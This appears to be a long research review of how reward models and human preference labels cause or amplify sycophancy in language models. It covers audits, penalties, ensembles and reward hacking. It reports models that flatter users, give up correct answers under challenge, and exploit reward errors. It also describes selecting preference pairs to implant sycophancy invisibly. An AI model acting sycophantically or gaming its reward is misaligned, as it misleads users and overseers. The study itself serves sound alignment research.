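To find the source of a tilt, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, P is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers.

If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and comparisons are unlimited, B equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones. In that case, weak optimisation makes agreement more common if B is positive and less common if B is negative. Agreement here means agreement with whoever is asking, so B can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. A reward model can therefore learn to favour agreement even from a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each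 side.

B can be negative even when a majority of raters favour agreement. Suppose that on 90% of mixed pairs raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and on the other 10% they pick it 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, and their weighted average is −0.09. The large negative log-odds in the small group outweigh the small positive log-odds in the large one, so B is negative and weak optimisation makes the policy less sycophantic.

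That gives little protection. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers accounts for all the defeats, the kind that urges the kiosk owner to mortgage his house. Optimisation discards those answers and promotes the milder flattery. From a base rate of 30%, agreement falls by less than 0.05 percentage points, then rises to 37% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 5. Now suppose the defeats occur because one warning in ten is outstandingly good. Agreement drops to 4% at β = 1. B and the win rates are identical in the two cases, so we cannot use them to predict what strong optimisation will do.

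Real choices fit the Bradley–Terry model only roughly, and Shapira and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average, the gap in mean reward is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, any B above about 0.22 guarantees a tilt towards agreement. If B doesn't exceed the error term, the fitted reward can tilt the other way. In one constructed case with four answers and cyclic preferences, B is 0.32, but the fitted reward is 0.07 lower on average for agreeing answers.

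It is less clear why B would be positive in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. If raters often do this because they share the user's mistake, the bias should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, since the person who wrote the false belief also judges the correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this practice produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than using separate labellers, but they do not test it.

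Comparing existing datasets can't settle whether people favour validation more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, raters and instructions. Across all the claims Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, valid or not, the margin in favour of the more validating answer was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, whose voters write the prompts themselves. It was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, whose instructions told crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. A proper test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same answers.

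### Reward models and the direction of drift

To see how often real reward models have this tilt, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". Others challenged the model's first reply and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

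The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The share of prompts favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models, so a larger model was no better within this size range. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply. The overall effect of optimisation therefore depends on how many prompts favour each kind of answer, how large the score gaps are, and how often the base policy gives both kinds of answer to the same prompt.

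The researchers next split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N selection to a different language model from the one that wrote the scored answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose in the first group and fell in the second, as the theory predicts. A version of the same model tuned by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point. This is weaker evidence because the comparison pools all the prompts and does not test the predicted direction for each group.

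The 30–40% figure should be treated with caution because the instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded. A reward model that rewards an encouraging tone could score the supportive answers higher without favouring agreement itself. The theorem also concerns the answers a base policy gives without such instructions, which may differ from those it gives with them. Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the model's favourite colour.

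An earlier experiment in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) shows that the choice of reward model can determine whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman asked OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how much the stated opinion changed the tone of the comments. As N rose to 32, best-of-N selection made the comments more sycophantic under UltraRM, a reward model trained on human and synthetic preferences, but less sycophantic under Starling-RM, which was trained only on synthetic preferences.

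Selecting answers with Starling-RM and training against it also gave different results. Starling-LM, which its developers tuned against that reward model, was marginally more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model they started from. With a difference that small and a test of 100 poems, chance could explain the result. Even so, the formula for π_β assumes exact optimisation, whereas a real training run stops early and changes many answers at once through shared parameters.

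Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how this tilt grew during reinforcement learning, using a language model as the grader. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write two scoring guides for each, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the instructions for writing it never mentioned sycophancy. The team then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using each guide.

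After 10 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The odds of agreement were then about 1.13 times as high, compared with 2.7 times in the kiosk example at β = 2. The researchers had also picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and for 20 values picked at random the gaps went in both directions. The steady growth still fits the account of amplification. It also gives some reason to doubt a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that feedback from models or explicit rules could avoid the biases of human raters.

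### A tilt that the labels do not show

Inferring the reward from raters' choices assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt. With real data, a reward model has to generalise, and it can acquire a tilt on prompts that nobody compared. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* documents what looks like such a case. When the researchers challenged OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on factual questions it had answered correctly, it abandoned the correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

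Its training pairs did not favour agreement. A language model scored how far each answer endorsed the user's stance, using the definition from Shapira and colleagues, and the chosen answers averaged 0.01 lower than the rejected ones on a scale from 0 to 1. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Only 11 of some 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a mistaken user.

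The likely explanation is that different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers. In nearly half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The reward that best explains such labels is log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the large and small models give to answer y, so an answer scores well if the large model is much more likely than the small one to write it. The large model gives in to challenges about 22 times as often as the small one, so this reward favours giving in, even though hardly any training prompts contain a challenge.

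Two more experiments support this reading. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs brought the rate of giving in down to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

The amplification theorem still holds, since it applies to any reward, regardless of how the reward arose. But the mixed-pair statistic is a less general guide to the effect of training. An audit of the pairs in this dataset would have found a preference for correcting false premises, yet training on them made the model more willing to abandon the truth.

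### The agreement penalty

If the reward favours agreement, the simplest correction is to subtract the advantage. Shapira and colleagues require that the trained policy agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they select the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise produce. They prove that only one such policy exists, and that ordinary training finds it when the reward on prompts with a false belief becomes

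r_corrected(y) = r(y) − λ·g(y), with λ = max{0, (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀)}

As before, g(y) is 1 for an agreeing answer, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the kiosk example, λ is 0.5 at every β, which cancels the lead and returns agreement to 30%. In the example with a few charming answers, λ is 0 at β = 1 and 0.47 at β = 3, so developers who increase the optimisation pressure may have to recalculate the penalty. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, it does not change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what training achieved.

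The correction only prevents an increase. A base policy that already flatters most users, as SmolLM3 3B did before its preference training, would keep doing so. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper derives a version with a single λ for all prompts. This version holds average agreement at the base level, so agreement can rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

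Applying the penalty requires judging both whether the answer endorses the user's belief and whether that belief is false. Without checking that the belief is false, training would penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model, a small classifier or a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity) to detect agreement. They warn that users often only imply their views, and that a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Optimisation may then favour answers that the detector misclassifies.

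Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a penalty of this kind. They trained a probe inside the reward model on about 400 examples and subtracted a multiple of its sycophancy score from the reward. Training on opinion questions alone made the probe mark any agreement as sycophantic, so they added film-review questions in which agreeing with a correct user counted as acceptable. With both UltraRM and Starling-RM, the penalised reward made comments on poems less sycophantic as N, the number of candidate answers, grew. But they tested it only by selecting among answers from an unchanged policy, and they left the question of how much it reduces performance for later work.

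In the more recent *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained models using a penalty on sycophancy. They built a reward from separately scored behaviours, with initial weights fitted to each model's own rankings of answers. A grader scored sycophancy by checking whether an answer changed in substance when the user's opinion was removed from the prompt. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the written principles guiding the rankings discouraged it. The researchers then made the weight negative, selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tuned three models on those answers.

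All three models became much less likely to rate the same text differently depending on whether the user liked it, even for a type of text not used in training. Some sensitivity remained, which Gaebler and colleagues attribute partly to grading errors. Even with a large penalty, training favours a sycophantic answer if the grader gives it a low sycophancy score. They also trained on answers from a fixed pool, so it is unclear whether a policy under continuing optimisation would learn to exploit those errors.

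These experiments show that penalties can work, but they don't test the theorem's minimal correction. Shapira and colleagues don't test it, so it remains unknown whether their correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty would.

Another approach uses no preference labels. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer each true-or-false question many times and predict how its other attempts would turn out. The model earned a higher reward for answers that were more common than it had predicted, and for accurate predictions. The rate at which it changed its answer under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method relies on counting identical answers, which is easy for true-or-false questions but much harder for advice about a kiosk.

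## Audits of what human preference labels reward

Developers have published several large preference datasets, so researchers can check whether raters tend to favor agreement. In an audit, researchers take pairs of answers that people have judged, describe how the answers in each pair differ, and estimate which differences predict the choice.

### Regressing choices on features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, carried out the first large audit that counted agreement with the user among its features. They drew 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the crowdworkers' choices:

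P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are tied. Each α is the feature's effect with the others held equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a readable list of features in place of a neural network, so the α's play the same role as the weights a and b in the running example. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, and a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The list therefore misses little that the larger model could use, although the two may still rely on different features.

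No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone ranked higher in some versions of the analysis. Truthful responses were also chosen more often. The belief-matching feature combines two of GPT-4's judgements, one about the user's stated beliefs and one about their implied beliefs, because the regression could not reliably separate their effects. Its high rank therefore comes from comparing the combined effect of two features with the effects of single features.

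Six points is a small effect, but optimisation can enlarge it. A 56% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. In the kiosk example, where the base policy agrees 30% of the time, that difference would raise agreement to 59% at β = 5.

### Do raters like agreement or only the truth?

Regression shows correlation, and users are often right. A rater who cares only about accuracy will often choose the agreeing answer for that reason.

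Suppose that each comparison pairs an answer that agrees with the user with one that disagrees, and that the user is right in 80% of cases. If raters pick the correct answer 88% of the time and give agreement no weight, the agreeing answer still wins 73% of comparisons, so raters appear to reward agreement. Adding truthfulness to the regression removes this apparent effect, but only if the truth labels are accurate. If they contain random errors, the regression attributes part of the effect of truthfulness to agreement, because agreement still helps predict which answer is correct.

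| Truth labels that are wrong | Win rate credited to truth alone | Win rate credited to agreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88% | 50% |
| 1 in 40 | 85% | 56% |
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 65% |
| 1 in 5 | 69% | 69% |

In this example, one wrong truth label in forty is enough to produce a six-point effect. Real crowdworkers probably follow the truth less closely, which would leave less for the regression to misattribute. To test for missing features, Sharma and colleagues hid each measured feature in turn and refitted the regression. The general pattern held. They also checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2. These checks make a large artefact less likely, but they can't rule out a small one in the truth labels.

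It would help to ask raters whether an answer they chose seemed flattering or correct. But *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that current work does not evaluate how people perceive it.

Cases where the user is wrong can also help separate the two explanations. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 answers intended to agree with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared this answer with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake.

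The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human comparisons, scored the sycophantic answer above a simple correction for 95% of misconceptions. That figure overstates any preference for agreement, because the sycophantic answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 and the correction had no supporting detail. Corrections with supporting detail usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

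Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with the fuller correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic answers were not flattering them. Their mistakes look more like failures to spot a convincing falsehood than a preference for agreement. The set of misconceptions is also small, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be true.

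Even so, such errors matter when a reward model selects answers. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The answers Claude 2's reward model selected were sycophantic for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers.

The Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded are better evidence that some people favour agreement itself. Voters favoured responses that validated invalid claims, which a preference for truth can't explain unless the graders often misjudged which claims were invalid. Preferences in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way, so the result seems to vary by dataset.

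Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because adding comparisons in which the user is mistaken will help only if raters don't like agreement for its own sake.

### Changing one feature at a time

A regression has to separate the effects of features that occur together, whereas an experiment can change one feature and leave the rest roughly the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each so that it exaggerated the feature. Rewriting also changes an answer in unintended ways, so they had the model rewrite the result again to remove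 the feature. They then compared the two rewrites, since any unintended changes the model tends to make should affect both.

Three people judged each pair by majority vote. For sycophancy, people chose the flattering version about half the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 points, so the result is consistent with both no preference and the six-point effect in HH-RLHF. The flattery could also be crude, as in a sample answer about exercise that praises the user's "insightful question". People might react differently to an answer that just tells the kiosk owner his plan is sound.

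The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a large public preference dataset. They also tested three commercial language models as judges. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their choices conflicted with people's more than half the time.

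On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different answers. They disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 50% if their choices had been unrelated to people's. The commercial judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, which is a concern for developers who replace human raters with language models.

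Some of these preferences may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was labelled better 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, it was labelled better 65.5% of the time. Those labels may have been sound, since jargon in ordinary answers probably often comes with expertise. The reward models still tended to favour jargon when the rewrites added it without adding expertise, while people did not. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

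To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate it, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Retraining lowered the average conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The improvement was uneven:

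| Feature | Change in conflict with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not already favoured flattery or lists more than people did. In the two-weight model, this can happen because the better answer in each new pair lacks the feature and always wins. These separating cases raise a − b, and no opposing labels keep it from rising too far. If good plans hold a + b at 2 and the new pairs push a − b up to 4, the weights become (3, −1), and the reward model penalises an answer for pleasing the user even when the praise is deserved. To teach the reward model to ignore the feature, the data would also need pairs that differ only in the feature, with labels split evenly.

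### Features that nobody chose in advance

The audits described so far can find only the features that researchers thought to measure. Movva and colleagues instead learned the features from the data. They converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such a list into a few recurring components, then represented each difference using about 4 of 32 learned features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated its effect on people's choices while controlling for length.

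The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on how developers generate its answers. If both answers in every pair praise a user's plan, the dataset can't show whether raters prefer praise. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Those in Community Alignment came from one model, prompted to express diverse values, and differed more in content.

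The preferences in the study's seven datasets often conflict. Raters in Community Alignment disfavoured answers that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while Reddit users favoured them. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and the resulting reward may not match any one group's preferences.

In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism won 12 percentage points more often, but preferences in the same dataset lean slightly against validating invalid claims. People who like an upbeat tone evidently don't necessarily like being told they are right, so "pleasing" can cover several features that affect preferences differently.

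In that dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The labels are therefore consistent with both "stay on topic" and "avoid mentioning the environment", which call for different answers when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions.

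The method is less suited to measuring sycophancy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the embeddings were unlikely to capture correctness, which left the regression without a usable measure of truth. They also embedded the answers without the prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer agrees with what the user said. The learned features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did, so they did not account for some predictable preferences.

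When a feature shows up in the answers, an audit can lead directly to a fix. Chatbot Arena voters strongly disfavoured refusals, often choosing toxic content instead. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this feature most strongly and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not measurably change.

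### Labels that a reward model does not reproduce

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied regression to a reward model's scores instead of people's choices. They distinguished two target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, from 17 spoiler features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that a reward model can learn unintentionally. They compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained without HH-RLHF and one also trained on it.

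Before that training, harmlessness, a target feature, lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points. Afterwards it raised the score by 2.09 points, while the bonus for eloquence, a spoiler feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Tone still had some influence after training. When the researchers had a language model restyle a sample of pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the chosen answer became less positive, and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

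The study also reports 26% "alignment resistance", the share of all 160,800 pairs in which the trained reward model gave a higher score to the answer that the human had rejected. Both versions of the model got the same 18% of pairs wrong, and the trained version also got wrong 8% that the earlier version had got right.

An error rate of 26% is ordinary for this kind of data. Sharma and colleagues' regression mispredicted nearly 29% of choices on the helpfulness part of the same dataset. Some of the 26% probably reflects poor or arbitrary labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two answers got the same labels in 73% of pairs. When the labels differed, they favored the human's choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. The low agreement on the second group could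 mean that the humans chose badly, or that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models share a bias.

### Stating the missing context

A label can also be hard to reproduce because raters have different tastes or interpret an unclear request differently. For example, a user who asks for an explanation of inflation might want two sentences or two pages. Such differences in taste and interpretation were the main causes of rater disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

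Some of these differences come from individual raters. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each annotator's weight on this one feature slightly improved predictions of that person's later choices.

Others come from what raters assume about the user. Context-aware preference modelling deals with these by stating the missing context before anyone judges the answers. If c stands for a possible context, the overall preference is an average over contexts:

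P(A preferred to B) = Σ P(c) · P(A preferred to B, given c)

In the example of the nervous founder with one weak point in her plan, 60% of raters would put encouragement first. This could happen if five in eight raters imagine that she is only sharing an early idea, and 90% of them choose the encouraging answer, while the other three in eight imagine that she is about to sign a lease, and only 10% of them choose it. The 60% would then look like a weak preference but combine two strong and opposite ones. A reward model without the context would learn a small lead for encouragement, whereas a model that receives it could learn a large lead for encouragement in the first case and against it in the second.

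This approach still requires someone to supply the right context when the model is in use, but the founder may never mention the lease. It also needs training pairs that cover the relevant contexts, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with missing combinations showed. Extra context also does not correct a bias, since raters who know that the kiosk owner is about to spend his savings may still prefer the praise.

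### Traits that no pair displays

All these audits assume that a trait the model learns will be visible in the answers. Logit-linear selection, a method of choosing preference pairs, shows that this assumption can fail. It starts with an instruction s describing a trait, such as "You are extremely sycophantic", and gives each pair a weight:

w = [log π(chosen | x, s) − log π(chosen | x)] − [log π(rejected | x, s) − log π(rejected | x)]

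Here x is the prompt and π is the probability that a language model gives to an answer. A pair gets a high weight if the instruction raises the probability of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. The method also divides the weight by the length of the two answers. The answers may differ by a slight shift in wording that no reader would connect with flattery.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a test on Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset. The researchers used a one-billion-parameter model and a sycophancy instruction to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Pairs selected this way appear unrelated to sycophancy, but DPO on them still made that model and four unrelated models more sycophantic than DPO on randomly chosen pairs did.

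Those pairs were selected on purpose, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* shows that the OLMo 3 dataset had a similar effect by accident, probably because the models that wrote its answers differed in sycophancy. The labels themselves were good by the standards of an audit. They rarely favoured an answer that endorsed a false premise over one that did not, and when the premise was true, they favoured the endorsing answer 87.3% of the time.

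The researchers tried to find the pairs responsible. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then removed the pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Logit-linear selection did no better. Training on the 25,000 pairs it weighted most highly raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on a random 25,000. A developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset at random without reducing the effect.

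Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the increase, which suggests that much of the signal came from the difference between the two sets of answers.

The result is limited to student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and to multiple-choice questions followed by a challenge. The rise from 12% to 32% also applies only to challenges that did not propose another answer, such as "Are you sure?" When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so preference training had little room to raise that rate.

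In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report a compatible pattern across 13 models from five families. Giving in to an objection was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained but appeared in every model with further training. That training begins with imitation, so preference labels can't be the whole explanation.

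People did not choose the preferred answers in the OLMo dataset either. Some labels simply followed which model wrote each answer. For the rest, GPT-4.1 usually judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate of giving in from 12% to 21%. The researchers suggest that more capable models write better answers and also tend to be more sycophantic, so a judge that picks the better answer will often pick one from the more sycophantic model.

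The mix of models seems to matter. The preference training of Tülu 3, which also used judged answers from a pool of models, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When the researchers replaced those answers with ones from the pair of models used for OLMo 3, one strongly sycophantic and one weakly, the rate rose to 27%. They recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

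Human raters could pass on sycophancy in the same way if they compare answers from models of unequal ability. A rater who always chose the clearer and more accurate answer, and never rewarded flattery, might still favour the more sycophantic model if that model is also the more capable one. An audit of the rater's choices would find nothing wrong. The experiments did not test this with human labels.

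## Reward models that fit the same labels and disagree elsewhere

Besides auditing the labels, researchers can find out what they leave undetermined by training several reward models on the same comparisons, changing one other thing, such as the random seed or the starting language model, and then scoring answers unlike those in the training data. If the reward models rank familiar pairs equally well but rank the new answers differently, the labels did not determine the new rankings, and the difference comes from whatever the researchers changed.

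This disagreement gives only a lower bound on how much the labels leave undetermined, because reward models can agree for reasons other than the labels. For example, five reward models trained only on good business plans might all score praise for the beach kiosk above a warning because they share a starting point or an architecture.

### Equal accuracy, different rewards

Early evidence came from simulated robots. Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot carried the spoon past the patient's mouth, also trained a robot arm to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it, reaching the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. In the training data, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, and spinning produced speeds far beyond any in the data. The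 learned reward scored the spinning arm well above a successful one, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in poor optimisation. When the researchers removed joint angles, speeds and other inputs irrelevant to the true reward, the policy improved drastically, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose only slightly.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze a learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. Usually, an agent practises while people (here, a simulated rater) compare its attempts, so the reward and the agent develop together. In tests with a simulated running robot, giving the original agent more practice between rounds of comparison made that agent better but made the new agents worse, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a well-practised agent supplies mostly good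 attempts to compare, which leaves the reward for clumsy, beginner-like behaviour almost unconstrained.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied the design to language. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. At the largest size, these models ranked an average of 71.4% of unseen pairs correctly on a summarisation task and 69.2% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The standard deviations were only 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

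The reward models diverged once the researchers used them to select answers. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Their scores are more informative than their picks, since several candidates may be about equally good. Reward models rated another model's picks fairly highly if they shared its pretraining seed, and significantly lower if they didn't. This gap persisted at every size. During reinforcement learning, the reward models also agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the penalty for drifting from the base policy was weak.

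Some variation remains even when the reward models share every pretrained parameter. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that use one frozen copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and differ only in the final layer, which produces the score. After training on the same data, the ten scores for a given answer had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt also varied substantially across the models, so they differed by more than a constant. The labels may not determine some combinations of the final layer's weights, as in the two-feature example, though stopping training early could produce similar differences.

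### What averaging can remove

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Such a group is called an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much it can help. Suppose that J reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. Then

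variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each reward model's error has variance σ², averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.2σ² when their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 0.6σ² when the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can't bring the variance below 0.5σ².

Selecting among more answers has the opposite effect, because it favours answers that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any error shared by all answers to a prompt, the score of the best of K answers overstates its quality by at most √(2v·log K) on average, where v is the variance of the error after averaging across the ensemble. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of five choosing among 32 answers has the same bound as a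 single reward model choosing among 8, but the ensemble's bound still grows with K, so it does not make unlimited optimisation safe.

Eisenstein and colleagues found similarly modest benefits. In a test on summaries, those selected by a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretraining seed, and to 90% with one that used five different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share the ensembles' errors, but a separate language model also rated the ensembles better than single reward models.

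In McKinney and colleagues' toy world, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the training data seldom covered the other room. Single reward models sometimes gave high scores to places in that other room, and new agents went there. Averaging five reward models lowered these accidental high scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

Averaging reward models does not help when they share an error. After reinforcement learning on the HH-RLHF data, about half of the policy's answers contained a list, even with an ensemble of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds. Lists appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, so raters had shown no overall preference for them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on each reward model separately, three of the five models produced the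 same habit, which was enough for it to persist when the rewards were averaged. In the summarisation task, the ensemble doubled the length of summaries, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The researchers think that optimisation moves the policy to answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

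Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't justify treating disagreement among reward models as a sign of possible error and agreement as a sign that the scores are right. Suppose five reward models all score praise for the kiosk 0.5 above a warning. The praise may be better by 0.5, or all five models may overrate it by that amount. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a reliable check of the facts or a report of how the kiosk did.

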